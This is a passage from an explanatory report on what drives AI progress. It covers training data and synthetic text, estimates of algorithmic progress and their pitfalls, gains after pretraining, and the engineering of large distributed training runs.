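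| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Efficiency gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both, measured together | about 15× | 1.57× |

Newer data raised scores 3.2 times as much as newer recipes did. The two improvements also seemed mostly independent. Patel and Han predicted each score by adding one number for the recipe and one for the data, which explained 88% of the variation between scores. The other 12% came from noise and from combinations of recipe and data that worked unusually well or badly.

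But multiplying the two gains gives 44×, about three times the gain that Patel and Han measured when they changed both. Effects can add up in test scores and still overlap when converted into compute, so combining separate estimates of progress is risky. The grid behind the 88% also had only one training run per combination, and the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, could have affected the results for some recipes.

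Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. Their largest runs used about a hundred-millionth as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. Much of the work on model design keeps larger training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which brings little benefit in a tiny model. Better data may matter less in large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well, and the results of Mohri and colleagues support this.

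How the collections rank also depends on the tests used. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, computer code and court opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because OLMES mostly tests ordinary English and general knowledge. The collections could have ranked differently on a programming test. Most of the data gains came from choosing better parts of the same Common Crawl archive, and developers cannot keep making gains this way forever.

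### Text that models write

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models or earlier versions of the same one. A model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to generate a token and 6N to train on one, so generating the data with a model as large as the one being trained adds only about a third to the compute. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate ten trillion tokens. On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $2 million, though generation usually runs at lower utilisation and so costs more.

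The main worry about training models on the output of other models is model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that if each generation learns from the output of the one before, the text becomes less varied and less realistic. This happens partly because rare facts are lost by chance. If a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model writes a million documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, and the successor then cannot learn it. Over several generations, more rare facts disappear and errors build up.

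This worry also applies to developers who do not intend to use synthetic data. At 100 billion words a day, OpenAI's models alone would generate 36.5 trillion words a year, nearly as much as all the good text in Common Crawl. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes such output as a growing pollution of the web.

Developers can mix synthetic text with human text instead of replacing it. In response to the collapse experiments, several groups, including Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024, found that mixing reduces or avoids the problem because the rare facts stay in the training data. Developers can also check a model's output, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. Keeping only the correct answers adds information that the unchecked output did not have. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems, learned entirely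 from synthetic examples. Answers about history or literature are much harder to check.

Recent models use a great deal of synthetic data. The training data released with *K2-Horizon* (2026) takes up about 21.6 terabytes, and only a quarter of it is web and question-answering text. The rest is mostly worked solutions in mathematics and code, rewritten text, and examples of planning and playing games. Mellum2's developers found that synthetic code, such as translations between programming languages and code reviews, complements code written by people, especially in smaller models. Model collapse is therefore a risk of careless reuse, but it has not stopped developers from using synthetic data on a large scale. It is less clear how far such data can extend a fixed stock of human text, and Patel and Han did not test this.

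### Data and tasks that developers buy

Paying people to write ordinary text would be far too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Social platforms and messaging services already each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, but using all of it would postpone the limit by only about a year and a half. Doing so would also violate people's privacy, and rival companies own different parts of the text.

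Companies therefore buy small amounts of specialised data. Snorkel AI used to sell software for labelling data and now sells finished training sets. 姚 reports that Snorkel's revenue grew 18-fold in a year and that investors value the company at more than $3.5 billion. To save experts' time, Snorkel has them write rules that a program can apply to many examples. For a cancer hospital in New York, specialists wrote eight rules for sorting patient records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model identified a type of breast cancer with 93% accuracy. Mecka AI, which recently raised $60 million, pays people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair machines, and sells the recordings to robot makers.

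Developers can also learn from their users, whose corrections and follow-up questions show where an answer failed. This gives companies with many users an advantage, but users often don't know the right answer and may prefer flattery to accuracy. Using their conversations raises the same privacy problems as using private messages.

Reinforcement learning has created demand for another input, the task environment. This is software that gives a model a job, lets it act, for example by editing files or using a web browser, and scores the result. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its model in both real and artificial environments. Specialist suppliers now build environments too. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped estimate the stock of text, left Epoch AI to co-lead Mechanize, a startup that makes virtual workplaces for training AI.

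A model can try the same task in an environment many times and learn from each attempt, so environments do not run out the way text does. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens in an attempt and then trains on them, the compute costs about eight cents under the same assumptions as before. Paying an expert $50 to write and check the task costs as much as about 640 attempts. The scarce inputs are then the expert's time and a scoring method that the model cannot cheat. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that leading developers spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

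## Algorithmic progress and how it is measured

Better training text and better model designs let a developer reach the same result with less compute, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, calls it software progress because much of it may come from data. Algorithmic progress is far harder to measure than the growth of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in leading training runs grows 4× to 6× a year, but the error bars on published estimates of algorithmic progress run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

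### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a developer trains models of many sizes with an older method and plots the loss of each against its training compute. The points form a falling curve. A newer method produces a second curve to the left of the first, because it needs less compute to reach any given loss. The horizontal distance between the curves is the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the older method needs / compute the newer method needs

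The table shows two such curves. The losses for the older method come from the corrected scaling law, and the newer method has a gain of ten.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, older method | Loss, newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 1.88 |

If methods become 3× more compute-efficient each year, a result that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 3.3 × 10²⁴ in a year and 10²⁴, a tenth as much, in 2.1 years. A developer still using 10²⁵ FLOP by then could get a result that would take 10²⁶ with today's methods.

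A single number can describe the gain from a newer method only if the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise the gain is a function of compute, f(C), where the newer method needs C/f(C) compute to match the older method's result at C. Until recently, most researchers assumed that the gain was constant.

### Estimates from past models

The earliest well-known measurement, now mainly of historical interest, dates from 2020. Danny Hernandez, a co-author of *AI and Compute*, and Tom Brown retrained a series of image-recognition models until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. In 2019 this took 1/44 of the compute it had taken in 2012, a gain of about 1.7× a year. The measurement compares real training runs, so it needs few statistical assumptions. But AlexNet's accuracy soon became an easy target, and a new algorithm may save a different amount of compute on a harder one.

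Retraining hundreds of language models would be too expensive, so Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study, used published results instead. It fitted a scaling law to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, with parameters and data becoming more effective over time. In simplified form, the law is:

L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which parameters and data become more effective. After t years, a model with N/e^(gt) parameters and D/e^(ht) tokens reaches the same loss as a model with N parameters and D tokens did at the reference date. Compute is 6ND, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^((g+h)t).

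The study found that the required compute halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, according to *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, an online research summary. Updated data gave a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year. The researchers also tried dozens of versions of the formula, which gave a wide range of rates.

A more basic problem is that the formula treats the quality of methods as depending only on the date, when some developers have better methods and data than others. Those developers may also have more compute. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that progress might have been as much as nine times slower than estimated. Anson Ho, who worked on the study, accepts that this may be a devastating objection.

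Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve that depends on its ability minus the test's difficulty. On their original scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then related ability to training compute F:

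ability = k × ln(F) + b

The parameter k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's Llama models averaged 0.168. Models within a generation are useful for this estimate because they share methods and data and differ mainly in compute. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so methods improved about 6× a year.

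This figure depends heavily on k. The first Llama generation gives 5× a year, the second 4× and Llama 3.1 20×, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their central estimate rose to 9× when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

A simpler approach is to pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach it has fallen. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, did this for models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated a fall of 16× to 60× a year, including gains from post-training. Trend lines like these often rest on a handful of models and can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for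 a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million times.

Such estimates can also omit some of the compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one that has already been trained. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% as much compute to train, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | Stated range |
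|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study (pretraining) | 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (mostly pretraining) | up to 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI (including post-training) | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | – |
| Epoch AI's best guess (all training) | early 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The newer estimates include gains that the older ones left out, so the higher rates for recent years do not prove that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's last figure is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, with an 80% interval. One comparison suggests a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on the MMLU exam.

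Progress of 10× a year is also hard to reconcile with the known changes in model design. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate would mean nearly a million-fold gain. Yet both are transformers, and the known differences between them seem far too small to explain a gain of that size.

### Removing the innovations one by one

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations directly. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

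| Component | What it does | Change tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a usable range | Before each attention step instead of after | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | Adjusts the parameters | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Position encoding | Tells the model the order of the words | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function | Lets the model learn relationships that are not straight lines | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
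| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how the size of the adjustments changes during training | Three common schedules | under 1.05× |

The gains from changes made to the transformer after 2017 overlapped. Multiplying them together predicts a gain of 3.55×, but a model with none of the changes needed only 1.33 times as much compute as one with all of them. Gundlach and colleagues compare measuring each gain separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a complete Model T because its other parts were not built for that engine, so the test exaggerates the value of a modern engine alone.

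They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, whereas a transformer can compare each token directly with the earlier ones. The researchers trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, they got these curves:

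transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, the gain was about 77 times. A transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those improvements give roughly the same gain at any scale.

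The second scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's, known as Chinchilla scaling. A developer following Kaplan's rule with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would train a 50-billion-parameter model on only 43 billion tokens. The loss from this poor balance, which Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the scaling law, grows with scale.

They combined all this to reconstruct the gain over LSTMs at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. GPT-4 used far more compute than that. The last column divides up the logarithm of the total gain.

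| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts | 2× | 9% |
| Other changes since 2017 | 1.3× | 3% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The figure for this design comes from other papers because it is hard to test in small models.

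The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues take from Epoch AI's 2024 study. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small untested improvements could explain some of the difference.

The total is much less certain than the small-scale results. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can move the total as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×. The researchers also found little earlier work on how best to scale LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. The Chinchilla figure uses the scaling law's original constants, and the corrected ones give about 2.4×. The transformer is by far the largest contributor with either set of constants.

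### Gains that need more compute to appear

According to the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is proportional to C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, so using 1,000 times as much compute makes the advantage about 15 times as large. Researchers comparing each year's models with an LSTM would therefore have measured steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented new algorithms after 2017, provided training runs had kept growing.

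The measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero. A fast rate measured against an old method does not guarantee that next year's methods will be better than this year's.

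Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much algorithms would have improved without larger training runs. In an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every seven months. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of the gain would have come from the transformer.

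Small developers therefore gain less from published methods than large ones do. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32× that doubling every two years would give over a decade. Researchers with little compute may overlook a good idea because it barely helps a small model. Forethought points out that a legal cap on the size of training runs would also lose its effect more slowly than the historical rates suggest.

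Some improvements may depend on scale more than Gundlach's table shows. Forethought cites two papers on mixtures of experts that found gains larger than 2×, with one reporting 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but both found that the gain grows with compute. Other techniques get worse with scale, as Mohri and colleagues found for data filtering.

This does not mean that most recent progress is an illusion, because an AI company has no reason to compare its models with LSTMs and probably compares them with its own models from a few months or a year earlier. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates such a comparison with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP,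 so the efficiency gain is about 3.3×. To exclude the effect of scale, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain is 2.5×.

The first figure is too high, but not by much, because compute grew only threefold between the measurements. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10× yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations of the first kind. If companies published both figures, outsiders could see how much of the gain depends on scale.

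### Why no single percentage divides the credit

The estimates above differ on how much of AI progress came from better methods rather than more compute. Over the period of Epoch AI's 2024 study, compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude and efficiency by a little over four, which puts the share from methods at 38%. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, and that about 0.3 units of this would have happened without more compute. That puts the share at 54%, with an uncertainty range of 18% to 91%. If methods improve 10× a year and training compute grows 5× a year, the share is 59%.

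These percentages would be hard to interpret even if every measurement were exact, because they rest on the assumption that each factor contributes the same amount whatever the level of the other. Gundlach's curves show what happens when this assumption is false. Each entry below is the compute an LSTM would need to match the model.

| | Trained on 10¹⁷ FLOP | Trained on 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
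| LSTM | 10¹⁷ | 10²² |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²⁵ |

Going from the small LSTM to the large transformer is a gain of 8.5 orders of magnitude. About 1.9 of these appear only when the developer makes both changes, so the share attributed to methods depends on which change is counted first. If the switch to the transformer comes first, it accounts for 1.6 orders of magnitude, or 18% of the gain, and the extra compute accounts for the other 6.9. If the extra compute comes first, it accounts for five orders of magnitude and the switch accounts for 3.5, or 41% of the gain. The data provide no basis for preferring either sequence.

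The developer would be 3.5 orders of magnitude worse off without the transformer and 6.9 worse off without the extra compute. These losses add up to more than the total gain because the part of the gain that needs both factors is counted in each.

Analysts who agree on how to split the credit can still disagree about what counts as a method. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay by someone with no experience of training language models, notes that this rate would compound to 16,000× over seven years. It estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer itself, have brought a gain of under 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.

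Double counting may explain part of the difference. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. When its engineers bring utilisation back to 60%, the company may call this a 1.5× improvement in methods, but anyone who measures the total compute of its runs has already counted the gain. Engineering gains of this kind, like those in the NanoGPT speedrun (a contest to train a small model as fast as possible), are also limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

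The essay checks its view against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. Cheaper hardware might explain a factor of six, better data eight, better learning algorithms five and engineering 2.5. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses. Without the hardware factor, the gain is about 100-fold, or 1.9× a year. That is slower than most estimates for large models, as one would expect if some methods help more at scale.

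Data makes a two-way split between compute and algorithms even less informative. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should treat data as a third factor, because they tend to call everything that compute does not explain "algorithmic". Millidge based this mostly on experience, without detailed evidence. Patel and Han later found in an experiment that small models gained more from newer data than from newer recipes (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026), which supports Millidge's argument for models of that size.

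### New evidence from 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Steady growth in compute cannot explain this. Under the corrected scaling law, 5× more compute each year removes about a quarter of the remaining avoidable loss, so loss should fall by less each year. Either compute jumped or methods improved unusually fast, or both.

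The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, using the compute it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the start of the acceleration as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, part of the fall is a delayed gain, and the new rate may not last. The losses were published without the compute used for each model, so outsiders cannot calculate a compute-equivalent gain from them.

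Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. More capable models therefore appeared within about a year and a half using less than a fifth of the compute, which is hard to explain without large gains from methods and data. This comparison doesn't cleanly measure the yearly rate of progress, because xAI and Anthropic may have differed in efficiency from the start.

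### Gains beyond pretraining

Most of these measurements capture only part of what developers do to improve a model. Pretraining loss, for example, does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so a study based on pretraining loss would not measure it.

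Researchers can express such gains as the extra pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues did this for individual improvements made after pretraining, such as giving a model tools, and usually found gains of 5× to 30×. The tenfold gain from the early reasoning models is the same kind of estimate. These figures are not directly comparable with savings in pretraining, because a reasoning model writes much longer answers and so costs more to run. The gain also varies with the task. A calculator, for example, helps much more with arithmetic than with translation.

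Anthropic has informally estimated progress in post-training at 3× a year, without explaining how it reached that figure. Outsiders can't check such an estimate because few developers disclose how much compute they use after pretraining. Measures based on training FLOP also miss techniques that let a model handle much longer documents, and programming tricks that make the same calculations run faster.

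The gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too. A model too weak to ever solve a task has no successful attempts to learn from, and Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones. If the gains do depend on scale, the methods behind reasoning models would have brought little benefit at the size of GPT-2, even if someone had thought of them in 2019. No one has published curves for reinforcement learning like those for LSTMs and transformers. They would be hard to produce because the result also depends on the pretraining, the data and the choice of tasks.

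## The engineering of large-scale training

A better training method is only useful to a large developer if it runs reliably on thousands of chips for weeks. When Meta trained OPT, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips in 2022, failures wasted 56% of the time, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Two years later Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips and lost less than 10% of the time to failures.

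Newcomers can now reuse much of this engineering. *ALLaM* (2024) describes an Arabic and English model whose developers started from Nvidia's free Megatron-LM software, which already included the main ways of dividing a model among chips.

### Dividing a model among chips

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. During training, each parameter typically needs 16 bytes of memory, which hold the parameter, a more precise copy of it, its gradient (how much a small change in the parameter would alter the error) and two running averages for the optimiser. The total is about 6.5 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a developer needs at least 81 of them just to store these values.

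In tensor parallelism, several chips share every matrix multiplication. Each chip holds a slice of the matrix and calculates part of the result, and the chips add up their parts before going on. They do this several times in each of the model's layers.

Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line. Each group of chips holds a few layers, runs them on a piece of text and sends the results to the group with the next layers. Gradients travel the other way in the backward pass.

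Data parallelism trains several complete copies of the model, each on different text. At the end of each step, the chips average the gradients from all the copies, so every copy makes the same adjustment.

Mixture-of-experts models also allow expert parallelism, which places the model's sub-networks, called experts, on different chips. The numbers representing a token travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, has 256 of these experts in most layers and uses eight for each token. DeepSeek's engineers found that the chips would spend about as long communicating as calculating, so they wrote a schedule that lets the chips do both at once.

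*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined these methods. For most of the training, eight chips shared each layer, 16 such groups formed a pipeline, and 128 pipelines worked in parallel, for a total of 16,384 chips. For very long documents, Meta also split the text between chips.

Only eight chips shared a layer because tensor parallelism required so much communication. Each training step covered 16 million tokens and took about six seconds. By a rough calculation, each chip had to send about 240 gigabytes per step for tensor parallelism, but only about 13 for data parallelism. Eight GPUs in the same server can each send about 450 gigabytes a second to one another, but only about 50 to other servers. The tensor traffic therefore took about half a second within a server and would have taken nearly five seconds between servers.

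### Why utilisation falls as clusters grow

Utilisation is the useful arithmetic a chip does per second, divided by its rated speed. When Meta trained the first LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, each A100 chip processed about 380 tokens a second. At six operations per parameter for each token, each chip ran at 6 × 65 billion × 380 = 1.48 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 47.5% of its rated 3.12 × 10¹⁴. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.5% because it also counts the operations that compare tokens with one another.

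The table adds figures from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data; *MLSYSIM* (2026), which models the performance of AI hardware; and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures.

| Training run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% |
| LLaMA 65B | 2,048 A100s | 49% |
| PaLM (Google) | 6,144 TPUs | 46% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
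| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 H100s | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 38–41% |

Utilisation clearly depends on more than the number of chips. ByteDance achieved higher utilisation than Meta on almost as many chips, partly because it used an older, slower type that is easier to keep busy. ALLaM's developers achieved between 43% and 54% on A100s, depending on the number of chips and how they divided the work.

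The two Llama 3 rows make a fairer comparison. Meta kept the amount of text in each step the same when it doubled the number of chips, because beyond a certain point more text per step barely improves the adjustment. Each pipeline therefore got 16 sequences of text instead of 32. The later groups in a pipeline wait at the start of a step and the earlier ones wait at the end, and with less text in between, this waiting takes up more of the time. As a fraction of the working time, it is

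(P − 1)/(V × M)

Here P is the number of groups in the pipeline, M the number of sequences, and V the number of separate slices of the model that each group holds. With 16 groups and eight slices each, the waiting adds 5.9% for 32 sequences and 11.7% for 16. This increase alone would lower utilisation from 43% to 40.7%, and Meta measured 41%.

Slow chips also matter more in a large cluster, because every chip must finish a step before any can begin the next one. If each chip has a one in 10,000 chance of being slow in a given step, slow chips will delay about 10% of steps in a cluster of 1,000 chips and about 81% in a cluster of 16,384.

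Some of the missing utilisation comes from a deliberate choice to save memory. Google discarded some results while training PaLM and recalculated them later. The 46% figure excludes this repeated work, and including it raises utilisation to 57.8%.

### Failures and recovery

Llama 3's training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of these interruptions were unexpected, about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* attributes 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, including 30% to the GPUs and 17% to their memory.

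At this rate, a single chip would run for almost six years between interruptions, about six times as long as in OPT's training. But a run on 100,000 equally reliable chips would stop every half hour.

To avoid starting again, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimiser's running averages. Saving too often wastes time on pauses, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If a save takes s minutes and failures come every m minutes on average, the best interval is roughly

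t = √(2 × s × m)

The table applies this to Llama 3's failure rate, with invented but plausible times for saving and restarting.

| Chips | Time to save | Time to restart | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 14 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 35% |
| 100,000 | 3 seconds | 1 minute | 1.7 minutes | 9% |

Larger clusters therefore need faster recovery. Engineers shorten the pause for saving a checkpoint by copying it into the server's ordinary memory and writing it to disk while training continues. They also keep spare machines running so software can replace a broken one without waiting for a repair. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) describes how machines joining the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on computers in different places, could fetch the latest checkpoint directly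 from another machine.

ByteDance reported in 2025 that its ByteRobust system had kept 9,600 GPUs training productively for 97% of a three-month run. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, the system detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in that period. These counts probably cover many other jobs, since a single run with that many failures would have stopped about every three minutes.

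Implicit failures are harder to handle because no machine reports an error. A faulty chip may just produce wrong numbers. ByteRobust looks for a fivefold jump in the loss or the size of the gradients. By then the wrong numbers have already affected the model, and engineers may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The loss can also jump when all the hardware works, if the calculations become unstable. Moonshot reported in 2025 that it had trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any such jump.

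### Fewer bits and less memory traffic

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, but they can stop a model from learning. The usual 16-bit format is only precise to within 1%, so if a training step changes a parameter by 0.1%, rounding removes the change. Developers therefore do the multiplications with 16-bit numbers and add the small adjustments to a 32-bit copy of the parameters.

DeepSeek-V3 was an early example of a large model trained using 8-bit numbers for most multiplications. A common 8-bit format only goes up to 448, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale factor. In tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

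Shorter number formats speed up a training run by less than they raise a chip's rated speed, because much of the work stays in longer ones or depends on memory. In the NanoGPT speedrun, one contestant moved several more calculations to 8 bits and made part of the model narrower, together cutting training time by 8.1%.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, reduces how much data a GPU moves to and from its main memory. In a transformer's attention step, the model scores how relevant each token is to every other. For 8,192 tokens, that makes a table of 67 million scores, and Llama 3 405B has 128 of these tables in each layer. Stored as 16-bit numbers, one layer's tables would fill 17 gigabytes. Older programs wrote these tables to main memory and read them back, which FlashAttention avoids.

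FlashAttention loads a small block of tokens into the fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits, calculates their attention scores, adds the scores' effect to a running total and discards the scores. The result is the same as standard attention's, apart from rounding. The backward pass has to recalculate the scores, but this takes less time than fetching them from main memory. Dao's group found that FlashAttention used a tenth as much memory as standard attention for texts of 2,000 tokens and a twentieth as much for 4,000, and trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as with a popular library. A 2024 version reached 75% of an H100's rated speed, up from 35% for the previous version.

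### Rehearsing on small runs

A developer can't afford to train a very large model several times to find the best settings, so it experiments on small models and extrapolates. Some settings have to change with the model's size. The learning rate, for instance, usually has to fall as the model gets wider. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the learning rate and the parameters' starting values so that the best settings stay about the same as the model widens. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion parameters, which outperformed the original GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning cost 7% as much as the full training run.

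Meta used small training runs to choose the size of Llama 3 and predict its score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It trained models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, fitted a scaling law to the results, and calculated that 402 billion parameters would be best for the planned 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To predict the score, Meta first extrapolated the probability the model would give to the correct answers, which changes smoothly with compute. It then used the small models and the older Llama 2 models to convert this probability into a percentage of correct answers.

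The forecast was only slightly too low, although the final run used almost 4,000 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. But it was a fairly easy forecast to get right, because Llama 3 answered over 90% of the questions correctly, and near the top of the scale even a large error in the first step of the forecast barely changes the predicted score.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a disappointing attempt at scaling up. Pretraining was still working. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figures, in which the loss kept falling through GPT-4.5 and later models. But GPT-4.5 scored 37% on a 2024 mathematics contest, while o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model released a month earlier, scored 87%. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers within five months. OpenAI could have predicted GPT-4.5's loss from small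 pretraining runs, but not that reinforcement learning would make a cheaper model better at mathematics.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

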